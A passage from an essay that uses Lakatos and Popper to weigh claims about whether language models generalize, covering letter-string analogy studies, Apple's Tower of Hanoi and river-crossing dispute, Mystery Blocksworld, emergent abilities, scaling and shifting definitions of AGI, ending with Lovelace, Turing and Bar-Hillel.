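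Blaming the failures on counting implied that GPT-4 should succeed if something else did the counting. This made the explanation testable, even though it sounds like an excuse, since a defender can find some missing skill behind almost any failure. Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 a tool for writing and running programs, without telling it to count anything. It often wrote code to look up the letters' positions, and it did about as well as the people in the comparison group, 99 of whom were given problems with single steps and 97 problems with double steps. Without the tool, GPT-4 did far worse than they did. The memorization account gave no reason to expect this recovery, so Lakatos would have counted it as a novel prediction that came true.

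The first version of the experiment had weaknesses. Of the 600 problems for each step size, plain GPT-4 answered 300, but GPT-4 with the tool answered only 60 because the researchers had to mark its long answers by hand. With so few answers, the experiment could have missed a gap of several points between GPT-4 with the tool and people. The instructions also differed. Plain GPT-4 had to give only its answer, while GPT-4 with the tool could reason in writing first, so the reasoning, rather than the tool, might have produced the gain.

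Webb and colleagues addressed the second weakness in the version they published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. GPT-4 with the tool got 22.5% right when told not to run code, compared with 21.7% for plain GPT-4. Letting GPT-4 reason in writing without the tool helped somewhat, but it still did much worse than people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were, when the distance was never more than two places, and it was right only 10.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Any of these tests could have contradicted the counting explanation.

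They also changed how they described the findings. In the preprint, 46% of the errors GPT-4 made with the tool followed a valid but simpler rule, as "ijke" does. In the published version the figure was 38%, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell had found for people and well above their 22% for GPT-4 without a tool. The researchers first wrote that the presence of the problems in the training data "cannot" explain GPT-4's success, but later called the success "difficult to explain" that way. They added that models might still rely on retrieval in other areas, such as logic. The softer claims rule out less, but they fit what the team had tested.

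### What the critics could still say

In their longer study, Lewis and Mitchell denied that the problems require counting. A person can see in the printed alphabet that *n* comes right after *t* without knowing that *t* is the ninth letter. GPT-4 could apparently identify the next letter too, since it had passed the comprehension checks.

Passing those checks did not show that GPT-4 had every skill the puzzles need apart from analogy. The checks supply one letter and the relation "next" and ask for the other letter, whereas the analogies supply two letters and require the solver to find the relation, which GPT-4 got wrong 89% of the time. Finding how two things are related is arguably the main part of making an analogy, though Webb and colleagues treat it as preparation that supplies the inputs for analogical reasoning. None of the experiments can decide between these views, because the disagreement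 is about what the word "analogy" covers.

Besides counting, the code turned the letters into numbers, so GPT-4 faced 6, 7, 8, 9 changing to 6, 7, 8, 10, which is a common kind of puzzle. A skeptic can say that GPT-4 had translated an unfamiliar problem into one that resembled its training data. Webb and colleagues accept this description, but answer that people also solve new problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 chose the translation by itself. This is a fair comparison with people, but it gives no new prediction. Webb and colleagues could make one by naming a kind of problem with no familiar translation and predicting that models would solve it. Lewis and Mitchell point out that the code helped less with sorting and with repairing a sequence, where numbering the letters was less useful, and that Webb's team had not tried the tool on symbol alphabets.

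The critics also object that counting violates the spirit of letter-string puzzles, which Hofstadter and Mitchell had designed to be free of arithmetic. This objection defines what counts as solving the puzzle, so no result could refute it. It would be stronger if they predicted that solvers who count will fail some puzzle that solvers who see the relation get right.

The new experiments in the longer study are better evidence. Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways and expected both changes to lower the score of a model that relied on similarity to its training data. When the empty cell could be anywhere in the grid, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 located the empty cell correctly in nine trials out of nine, so it had not misread the grid. When symbols replaced the digits, GPT-4 still scored 79%. Symbols have no order, so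 that set left out the puzzles in which numbers rise or fall and may have been slightly easier.

The symbols are a problem for critics who think models need familiar material. Filling a gap in the middle of a grid takes no more counting than filling one at the end, so the moved cell is a problem for the counting explanation. A defender could suggest that GPT-4 was good at continuing a text and bad at filling gaps, but that would be a second explanation that needs its own test. Webb and colleagues' 2025 reply to the shorter study still cited the matrices as evidence of generalization and did not discuss the moved cell.

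Lewis and Mitchell also retested GPT-4 on 18 story problems. It chose the right story 18 times out of 18 when that story came first and 13 times out of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way. This is a defect in GPT-4's judgment, but answer order has little to do with what was in the training data. Lewis and Mitchell then reworded the right stories so that their sentences no longer ran parallel to the original story's. GPT-4 fell from 31 correct out of 36 (86%) to 26 (72%), and people fell from 78% to 70%. Eighteen stories are too few to tell whether GPT-4 really lost more than people did.

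### Children and newer models

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Each person and model attempted five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then equivalent puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in an ordered list of symbols, which the researchers told the children was a secret code. The table gives the average percentage correct.

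| Group | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The people did as well with unfamiliar symbols as with familiar letters, but every model did worse. When the researchers tested each rule separately, the models could still repeat letters in the unfamiliar alphabets but struggled to find the symbol just before a given symbol or two places after it. This supports the explanation Hodel and West had offered for GPT-3's two successes, but it also fits the counting explanation, so it does not favor either side.

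Claude 3.5's results are harder for the defenders to explain. It named the neighbors of a symbol about as well as the neighbors of a letter, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%. The counting explanation can still account for this if Claude was bad at judging the distance between two given symbols, but the study did not test that ability.

The models, unlike the children, were also limited to writing ten tokens, so they had to respond without written reasoning or tools. The results therefore show only what these models could do in an immediate answer, which is a narrower finding than the title suggests.

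Stevenson and colleagues suggest that models cannot form a working representation of a new alphabet on the spot and need one already stored in their weights. They rely partly on *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), which looked inside models for reusable representations of abstract concepts. It found them for "antonym" but not for "previous" or "next", and Llama 3.1 70B did worse on letter strings the further an alphabet departed from the usual order. The suggestion was a good move for the critics because it proposed a mechanism that other researchers could look for. It also implied that models would keep failing at new alphabets unless they could run code.

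By late 2026 at least one model could solve the shuffled-alphabet problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five recent models the problems from Webb's reply and described no code tool. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the single-step problems and 97% of the double-step ones, and Kimi K3 solved 91% and 85%. GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%, below the human average of 51.5% on the double-step problems. Performance varies widely between models, but the general claim that language models cannot solve these problems without a tool looks false.

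GPT-5.4's success also fits the counting explanation, if newer models have learned to keep track of positions as they reason. But nobody has tested GPT-5.4's counting separately, and a model that had only become better at analogies would produce the same scores.

Skeptics have a new reason to ask about memorization. All 1,200 problems used the same shuffled alphabet, and the code for generating such problems had been public for about two years when OpenAI released GPT-5.4, so the alphabet may not have been new to GPT-5.4 as it was to GPT-3. GLM-5.3's low scores suggest that having the problems online does not guarantee success, but they don't rule out that it helped GPT-5.4. A fresh shuffle would test this easily, and Long and colleagues recommend trying other alphabets. A skeptic who asks for this test is refining the objection, as long as they accept the result.

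Success with letters may not carry over to the other puzzles. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on text versions of Raven's matrices, then added uncertainty about the cells' contents. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 81% to 23%. A specialized program that combines a neural network with explicit rules fell only from 99% to 88%, so the altered puzzles could still be solved.

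### Whether robustness was part of the claim

The critics first asked whether GPT-3 had memorized its answers, but by late 2024 they were mostly asking whether models were as robust as people. Webb and colleagues had claimed "a very general capacity", so it was reasonable to test other alphabets and layouts. They could object that they had compared scores on particular problems and never promised that the scores would survive every alteration. But robustness would have been a new condition only if they had limited their claim to GPT-3 scoring higher than students on these puzzles.

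Models should be judged against human robustness, because people are not perfectly robust either. People lost eight points when the stories were reworded and got barely half of the double-step problems right. Lewis and Mitchell tested people on every alteration they made, which kept the comparison fair. GPT-5.4 now does far better than people on the shuffled alphabet. Critics who still think that models lack human robustness need to name an alteration that people handle and current models do not. Moving the cell was such an alteration for GPT-4, and repeating that experiment on newer models would show whether it still is.

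When Lewis and Mitchell (2025) published the longer study in a journal, they changed "Large Language Models" in its title to "GPT Models". The evidence supports this narrower claim for the models they tested, but the claim predicts nothing about later ones. Stevenson and colleagues took more of a risk by asking whether generalizing to unfamiliar domains is what separates human intelligence from artificial general intelligence. They want to test this with new tasks far from anything in the training data. Their proposal can be proven wrong only if they count a model's success on such a task as evidence against it, even if its developers turn out to have trained it on something broadly similar.

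## When do explanations of a model's failures protect the claim that it generalizes?

Webb and colleagues blamed GPT-4's failures at analogies on poor counting, and then checked by letting the model run code. People who defend language models have several explanations of this kind, and they often offer one without checking it. Any of them can be true in a particular case. Testing one means changing the supposed cause, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the failure goes away.

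### The usual explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts if true | When it predicts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt was bad | One better prompt, fixed beforehand, also works on new questions | The defender writes a new prompt after each failure |
| Tokenization | Errors cluster on tasks about letters or digits, and shrink when the characters are spaced out | The task has nothing to do with letters or digits |
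| The answer was too long for the output limit | Failures begin near the limit, and shorter answers cure them | A failure far below the limit still counts as a length problem |
| The model had no tools | The same model succeeds when it can run code | The tool may be anything, including a program that solves the puzzle |
| It had too little time to think | Accuracy rises as the model writes more before answering | Nobody says how much time would be enough |
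| The next model will do it | A named kind of model reaches a named score by a certain date | There is no date and no score |

Language models process text as tokens, which are often several letters long, so a model asked how many times *r* appears in "strawberry" does not receive the letters one by one. If this causes the model to miscount, putting spaces between the letters should help.

The promise that the next model will fix a failure has a good record. A reader of *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* complained that people go on citing studies of models' faults long after developers have fixed them, which is true of several studies in this debate. But a good record only justifies a forecast, which needs a specific score and date. Critics can make the opposite mistake and hold a view that no future model could change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus may be an example.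 According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he thinks that even a model with enough training data to answer every reasoning problem would be something like a giant lookup table, though that summary comes from an opponent and Marcus might put it differently.

### One failure and a hundred failures

In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen, who had experimented at length with GPT-3, defended blaming the prompt for a model's failures on the grounds that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Sampling means giving a model a prompt and reading what it writes. A right answer shows that the model can produce it, but after a wrong answer it remains possible that another prompt might have worked.

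The maxim is sound for single failures. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that an OpenAI model solved 18% of a set of arithmetic word problems. When they added the words "Let's think step by step", it solved 79%. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first score that the model could not do such problems.

The maxim becomes a problem when people apply it to every failure. "Some prompt would get the right answer" is a claim that something exists, and Popper pointed out that no observation can refute such a claim, because the thing may always be somewhere nobody has looked. The claim becomes testable once someone limits the search. Suppose a defender says that at least one reasonable prompt in twenty would work. If a hundred different reasonable prompts all fail, the defender is almost certainly wrong, since the chance of that happening would be at most about 0.6% if the claim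 were true.

The other half of the maxim also needs care. A model that guesses on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, so a defender who tries ten prompts and reports the one that worked has not shown that the model knows the answer. Critics also rely on the maxim's logic when they suppose that the training data contains a copy of the question that nobody has found.

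### Apple's puzzles

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, all at Apple, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles instead of standard mathematics tests, which may have leaked into the training data. They put the rules in the prompt and could make each puzzle as large as they liked.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In the river-crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and restacking blocks.

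The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely on larger ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, but the models began to fail at seven or eight and soon solved nothing. They failed at river crossings with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed completely, the models also wrote less before answering, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities" for planning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus took the study as further proof that models do not reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

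### Impossible river crossings

The most damaging reply was Alex Lawsen's short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen pointed out that a boat for three cannot take six or more pairs across under these rules, so Apple's scoring program had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that have no solution.

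Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably solved crossings with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 trips. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of trips work.

Apple's team then removed the puzzles with six or more pairs but kept its conclusion, because its models had already failed at three pairs. It also declined to use the larger boat, arguing that this changes the puzzle and makes it a poorer test of planning. The objection has some merit, because with a boat for four, one pair can ferry the others across, and solving the puzzle for 100 pairs means repeating one short routine. But the models had failed to repeat a routine accurately in the Tower of Hanoi, and here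 Gemini did so for 200 trips. The result also counts against Apple's guess that models fail at river crossings because the web has few examples with many pairs, since 100 pairs should then have been harder than five.

### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen attributed the models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi to the output limit. In his first draft he assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks would then take more than 300,000 tokens, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write 64,000. It would reach that limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models' accuracy collapsed.

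Readers objected that the models do not rewrite the list of moves, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. Written once, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, and a limit of 64,000 tokens is enough for twelve disks. So the models had failed long before they reached the limit. Lawsen acknowledged this but wrote that his high-level conclusion "remains unchanged", because the models might be stopping at limits that they only perceived.

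His first explanation was wrong, but it predicted the size at which the models should fail. His revised explanation relies on a perceived limit, which could be anywhere, so it fits a collapse at any size. On its own, the revision therefore looks like goalpost moving, but it does have testable consequences, which other researchers worked out.

If a model gives up because it expects the answer to be too long, its output should state this or leave the list of moves unfinished. Apple's team found that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move came at around move 40. Saving space does not explain an illegal move at that point.

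Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) did find that models gave up. In *Lost in Context*, they tested six models with up to 12 disks and used a panel of language models to identify the attempts in which a model abandoned the puzzle as too long. Such attempts made up 73% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% for DeepSeek R1, both of which were in Apple's study, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

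A model that gives up might have failed anyway. To check, Igbinedion and colleagues trained a small open model on solutions in which no model had complained about length, then tested it on puzzles of other sizes. With seven disks, signs of giving up fell from 63% of attempts to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of thirty. So this model often gave up, but it would rarely have solved the puzzle otherwise.

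Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks up. Together, these tests refute the output limit, real or perceived, as the main explanation, though it may account for many failures of particular models.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This was a weak test because he ran few trials and because the program is a standard exercise for beginners, so a critic who thinks that models retrieve familiar text would also expect them to produce it. Marcus reports in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that Lawsen has since admitted that the whole comment was a joke, but the impossible river crossings were still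 a real mistake.

### Small errors that add up

Lawsen mentioned and set aside a simpler explanation, that the model makes errors at a small, constant rate per move. A model that makes each move correctly 99.5% of the time will solve the puzzle 86% of the time with five disks, 53% with seven, 8% with nine, and almost never with ten. Its performance seems to collapse suddenly because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

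*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse is a sign of pattern matching. Yet the same paper gives the formula for accumulating errors and notes that it leads to a sharp collapse. By that formula, a model that understood the puzzle perfectly but made one mistake in every 200 moves would also collapse abruptly, and the test would wrongly class it as pattern matching.

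Unlike the output limit, the explanation also predicts that models will fail on long lists even when given the method, as Apple found. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports the same failure with ten disks whose sizes were randomly relabeled, so that a memorized list of moves would be useless. The prompt gave an explicit rule for choosing each move, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

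The strongest prediction is that voting among repeated answers should remove the errors if they are occasional slips. If a model does not understand the puzzle, its votes should often agree on the wrong move. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each move went to a separate copy of a model, which received only the information needed for that move. The researchers sampled answers until one led by a fixed number of votes, and discarded answers in a suspicious format. Using fairly small models, the system finished without an error. By their formula, a model that is right 99% of the time on each move needs a lead of only four votes to have about a 99% chance of completing the million moves.

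This is the kind of success Lakatos asked for, since nobody who thought that models could not do the puzzle would have expected it. But it only partly supports the defenders, because people broke the puzzle into steps before the models started. The experiment shows that models can apply a rule reliably, but leaves open whether they could have organized the work themselves.

Slips do not explain every failure. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini work on the puzzle in dialogue, the pair began to struggle at four disks, making legal moves back and forth without progress. That looks more like a failure of planning. Apple also found that Claude made its first mistake sooner with 12 disks than with ten, which a constant error rate does not explain.

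Apple's team responded to the idea that long lists fail by bad luck. Models normally pick each word partly at random, so the team switched the randomness off for DeepSeek R1, and R1 still collapsed. But this removes only the errors that come from random choice. If the model's most likely next move is wrong once in 200 times, it will still make errors with the randomness off.

### Tools, and what survives of Apple's claim

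Defenders say that models should be allowed a computer or at least a notepad, because a person who had to make a thousand moves without an error would use one. Apple's team answers that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. It adds that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so letting a model run one would show nothing about its reasoning.

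The explanation's prediction held up when tested. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) gave Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8, recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, problems built on logic circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both models collapsed on the deep circuits. When they could write and run code, their accuracy at each step stayed far more stable. The result also bears on Bubeck's assurance that OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onward no longer have the problem Apple described. Sol 5.6 is a later model by the company's numbering, and it still collapsed on long problems without tools, though the paper tested it on logic circuits rather than Apple's puzzles.

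Newer models can solve harder versions of puzzles like Apple's. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles with strict checking programs. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of the tests and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level of difficulty. On logic puzzles that require finding true-or-false values to satisfy a list of conditions, GPT-5 Pro was perfect up to the sixth level, while most of the others failed from the third. Hardly any model solved even the easiest sudoku, but this may reflect formatting as much as reasoning, since any deviation from the required layout counted as a failure.

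Apple is still right that models of 2025 and 2026, working alone and without tools, do not reliably carry out very long procedures. It doesn't follow that they cannot generalize beyond a certain complexity, because the same models recover when something else catches their mistakes. The broad defense is no better supported, since a model that writes a textbook program for a textbook puzzle has not shown that it can handle an unfamiliar one. Apple's team says that testing models with tools would be informative on puzzles that no known program solves, where the model has to work one out. Defenders could accept that test, and critics would find a good result on it hard to explain away.

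### Renamed blocks

Kambhampati's laboratory had been testing planning for longer than Apple had. In its standard puzzle, Blocksworld, the solver instructs a robot hand to stack blocks into a required arrangement. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 such problems after seeing one worked example.

They then changed the words to make a version they named Mystery Blocksworld. Picking up a block became "attack", and one block being on another became one object "craving" another. The prompt defined the new terms and the logic was identical, so the change would not affect an ordinary planning program. GPT-4 solved about 4% of the problems.

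Defenders have some grounds for blaming the prompt here. "Attack" and "crave" have usual meanings that a reader has to suppress, and people would probably find the renamed puzzle harder too. But if misleading meanings were the problem, random strings of letters should be easier than misleading words. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, it solved 53% of the problems with misleading words and 37% of those with random strings. Losing the familiar words seems to have hurt the model more than misleading words did.

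The same test gave defenders their best evidence that the next model would succeed where earlier ones failed. o1-preview solved 98% of the ordinary problems. No earlier model had solved more than 5% of the renamed problems, but o1-preview solved about half, so any prediction that this score would stay near zero was wrong.

Kambhampati's group accepted the improvement and tested its limits. On ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved about 24%. It also often produced plans for problems that have no solution. The group classed o1 as a "large reasoning model", separate from the language models that it had said could not plan. If it had stopped there, the distinction would have been monster-barring, because it protects the old claim from the best counterexample. But before further tests, the group attributed o1's gains to extra training and to computation at the moment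 of answering, which implies that models without them should keep failing.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues gave planning problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a well-established planning program. All three models did worse when the team replaced the names in the problems, though the drop was smaller than those reported for earlier models. Like o1's results on the ciphers, this fits neither pure recall nor a fully general method.

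### Sudden abilities and the scoring that produced them

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are emergent, meaning that small models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' scores. This gave defenders of the claim that models generalize a reason to expect that a larger model would do what a smaller one could not. The idea was also dangerous, because if abilities arrive without warning, no failure by a current model is evidence about future models.

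In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that the scoring made steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily with model size, from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

When they gave credit for partly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement with size became smooth. When they used many more test questions, small models that had appeared to score zero did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tasks appeared under just two kinds of scoring, both of which make small gains hard to see. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition programs by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

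Wei had mentioned the possibility in the original paper, and answered that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people want, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. That is true, and it leaves in place the narrower claim that useful performance can rise steeply. This claim no longer includes unpredictability, because someone who tracks the smoother measure in small models should be able to forecast when a larger one will become useful, and researchers can check such forecasts. In 2026, Igbinedion and colleagues still described the question as actively debated.

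Both sides have to judge all-or-nothing scores consistently. Defenders who treat a jump in such a score as proof of a new ability can't dismiss the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as a distortion, and critics who call the jumps a mirage can't take the collapse at face value.

### From more data to more thinking

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text fell along a regular curve as developers increased its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Many people inferred that larger models would keep acquiring abilities, and this was the optimists' central prediction for several years. In late 2024 several news organizations reported that the gains from this kind of scaling were shrinking at the leading companies. By then, attention had moved to reasoning models, which improve when they do more computation while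 answering.

Critics think that when one kind of scaling slowed, its supporters rescued the claim that scaling works by applying the word to another kind. Marcus thought the Apple study showed that the second kind had failed as well.

The order of events partly favors the defenders. In 2021 the researcher Andy Jones found that, for programs that play the board game Hex, about ten times more computation in training could replace about fifteen times more during play. The idea that one kind of computation can substitute for the other was therefore on record before the reported slowdown. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published a graph showing that accuracy in a mathematics contest rose steadily with the time spent thinking. This implied that later models would do much better at mathematics if they thought for longer, and they did. In the MathArena tests, reasoning models later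 solved new contest problems that all earlier models had failed to solve.

By Lakatos's standard the change was progressive, because the new version correctly predicted successes in mathematics. This does not show that the old version was right. The companies' own change of direction counts against the claim that more text and larger models would be enough.

Apple's study also suggests that longer thinking helps only on some problems. On an established set of 500 mathematics problems, Shojaee and colleagues let ordinary models use as many tokens as reasoning models by making several attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The ordinary models did about as well. Reasoning models did better on harder contests and on puzzles of medium size, but both kinds failed on the largest puzzles. Anyone who claims that more thinking helps therefore needs to say on which problems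 it helps. If the gains from thinking time slow down too, and supporters find a third thing to scale, "scaling" will have come to mean whatever works next, and no slowdown could then refute the claim that scaling works.

### Claims whose evidence is hidden

Defenders can also protect a claim by withholding evidence that might refute it. This is Mossel's central charge in *The Refutability Gap*, and it goes beyond his demand for searchable training data. Companies update their models continually, so other researchers, and even the original team, may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports of discoveries rarely include all the prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a person or the model had the important idea. Failed attempts mostly go unreported, and nobody says what the same researchers could have achieved with the same money and time but without the model.

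The point about failures is the strongest, because a press release can look the same whether a model solved a problem after two attempts or a thousand. Mossel gives some credit to a study of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and improve programs, because the researchers chose a list of 67 mathematical problems beforehand and limited the time. A fixed list makes it possible to count failures, but he still objects that the researchers did not publish all the prompts and failures or the total computation.

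Defenders can reply that Mossel's own examples show people can refute claims of machine discovery without the hidden material. DeepMind said in 2023 that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, but Mossel reports that chemists examined the published structures and found many of them to be unstable or trivial variations on known compounds.

He also applies the rule unevenly. He cites GSM-Symbolic as strong evidence that models retrieve rather than reason. But if nobody can tell reasoning from retrieval without the training data, nobody can establish retrieval without it either. If he counts a drop in scores on altered questions as good evidence for retrieval, he should count success on them as good evidence against it.

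Finally, the claims require different evidence. Readers can check that a model produced a correct proof by reading the proof, whatever the company hides. Checking that the proof was new requires a literature search. Showing that the model found it alone requires the transcript, and showing that models speed up research requires a record of the failures and a comparison group. Mossel's complaint is right about the last two claims, which are also the ones companies have most reason to make. A company could address much of it by keeping a fixed version of the model available and publishing the list of problems before starting.

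### The changing meaning of AGI

Some critics also argue that the field's changing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system with roughly human abilities in every area, are a symptom of a degenerating research programme. On their account, AGI once meant human-level intelligence, and the test was to pass for a person in conversation. When chatbots began to do that, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed graded levels of AGI in 2023. OpenAI defined it as the ability to outperform people at most economically valuable work. By 2026 a group of academics was arguing in *Nature* that existing systems already qualify, under a definition that does not require a body or autonomous action. The critics say each change lowered the standard in response to an embarrassment and predicted nothing new.

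Part of this history is wrong. OpenAI's definition dates from its 2018 charter, before any of the embarrassments it supposedly answered. Dropping the conversation test raised the requirements, because machines were passing it. The sequence also combines definitions from two rival companies and some academics, and a new person joining the argument doesn't mean that a programme has retreated.

A more basic reply is that a definition predicts nothing by itself. Lakatos judged research programmes by their theories, and the theories here are forecasts, such as that models will reach a certain score or do a certain job by a certain year. These forecasts can turn out right or wrong whatever people call the result. The critics made forecasts too. When leading models solved only about 1% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark designed to resist memorized methods, some critics took this as confirmation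 of their view. By the end of 2025, the best models solved more than half.

The charge does hold in one case, when people define AGI by listing what current systems do and leaving out what they don't. Their announcement that AGI has arrived is then true by definition, like the theorem about Eulerian polyhedra. They can avoid this by predicting what a system that meets their definition will be able to do next year, or by using a definition written before the system existed.

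## What became of the claims that AI could never do something?

Some people define AGI so that existing systems already qualify. Skeptics are accused of moving the goalposts the other way, by claiming that machines will never do something and then, when a machine does it, deciding that it was never a sign of intelligence. The accusation has some truth, but several of the famous claims were narrower than their retellings, and the people who made them responded to later events in quite different ways.

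When evidence challenges a claim, its author can concede or make a narrower claim that could also be proved wrong. Sometimes the author can truthfully reply that the claim was always about a machine's inner workings or about meaning. The remaining option is to redefine the claim's terms so that no machine could ever be a counterexample.

### From Lovelace to Turing's list

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. Lovelace was warning readers not to exaggerate the powers of one machine, though people still quote the line as a verdict on computers in general. She added that people who have overrated something new tend to undervalue it afterwards, and she thought that only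 building and using the engine could fully settle how much mathematics it could handle.

Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed testing machines by whether their typed answers could pass for a person's, read her the same way. He thought she had no evidence that the Engine could think for itself, but that this does not show that no machine could. He then answered two stronger versions of her remark. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from teaching or well-known principles. The second was that a machine can never surprise us, and he replied that machines often surprised him because he calculated carelessly. He expected critics to object that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. That objection would apply to any machine and, as he pointed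 out, to a surprising person or book as well.

Turing also collected sixteen things that people said a machine would never do: be kind, resourceful, beautiful or friendly, have initiative or a sense of humor, tell right from wrong, make mistakes, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, make someone fall in love with it, learn from experience, use words properly, think about itself, behave as variously as a person, or do something really new. People usually gave no argument for these claims. He suspected that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one purpose and useless for anything else. He attributed many of those machines' limits to small storage, since until recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been rare.

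This diagnosis has held up well. Learning from examples is now the standard way to build an AI system, chatbots use words properly and behave in very varied ways, and some users have fallen in love with them. The remaining items, such as falling in love or enjoying strawberries, mostly depend on whether a machine feels anything, and its performance cannot settle that. Turing thought many of the sixteen were disguised forms of the argument from consciousness.

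In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and knew that it had written it. Turing suggested questioning the machine about its poem, as examiners do to find out whether a student has only learned something "parrot fashion". In his example, the machine is asked why its poem compares the beloved to a summer's day and not a spring day. It answers that "spring" would not scan, and that "winter" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought Jefferson would be impressed by a machine that could consistently answer like this.

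In 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Chatbots can now write sonnets, but someone who shares his view can still say that the feelings are missing. This is consistent with what he wrote, since his condition was about the cause of the poem. But it makes the quality of the sonnet irrelevant to the argument, because a machine that wrote a bad sonnet with feeling would meet the condition better than one that wrote a good sonnet without it.

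### The box in the pen

The philosopher Bar-Hillel, who organized the first conference on machine translation, made a famous claim about what computers could never do with language. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he gave the example of Little John, who is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." He assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play, and claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to choose the enclosure.

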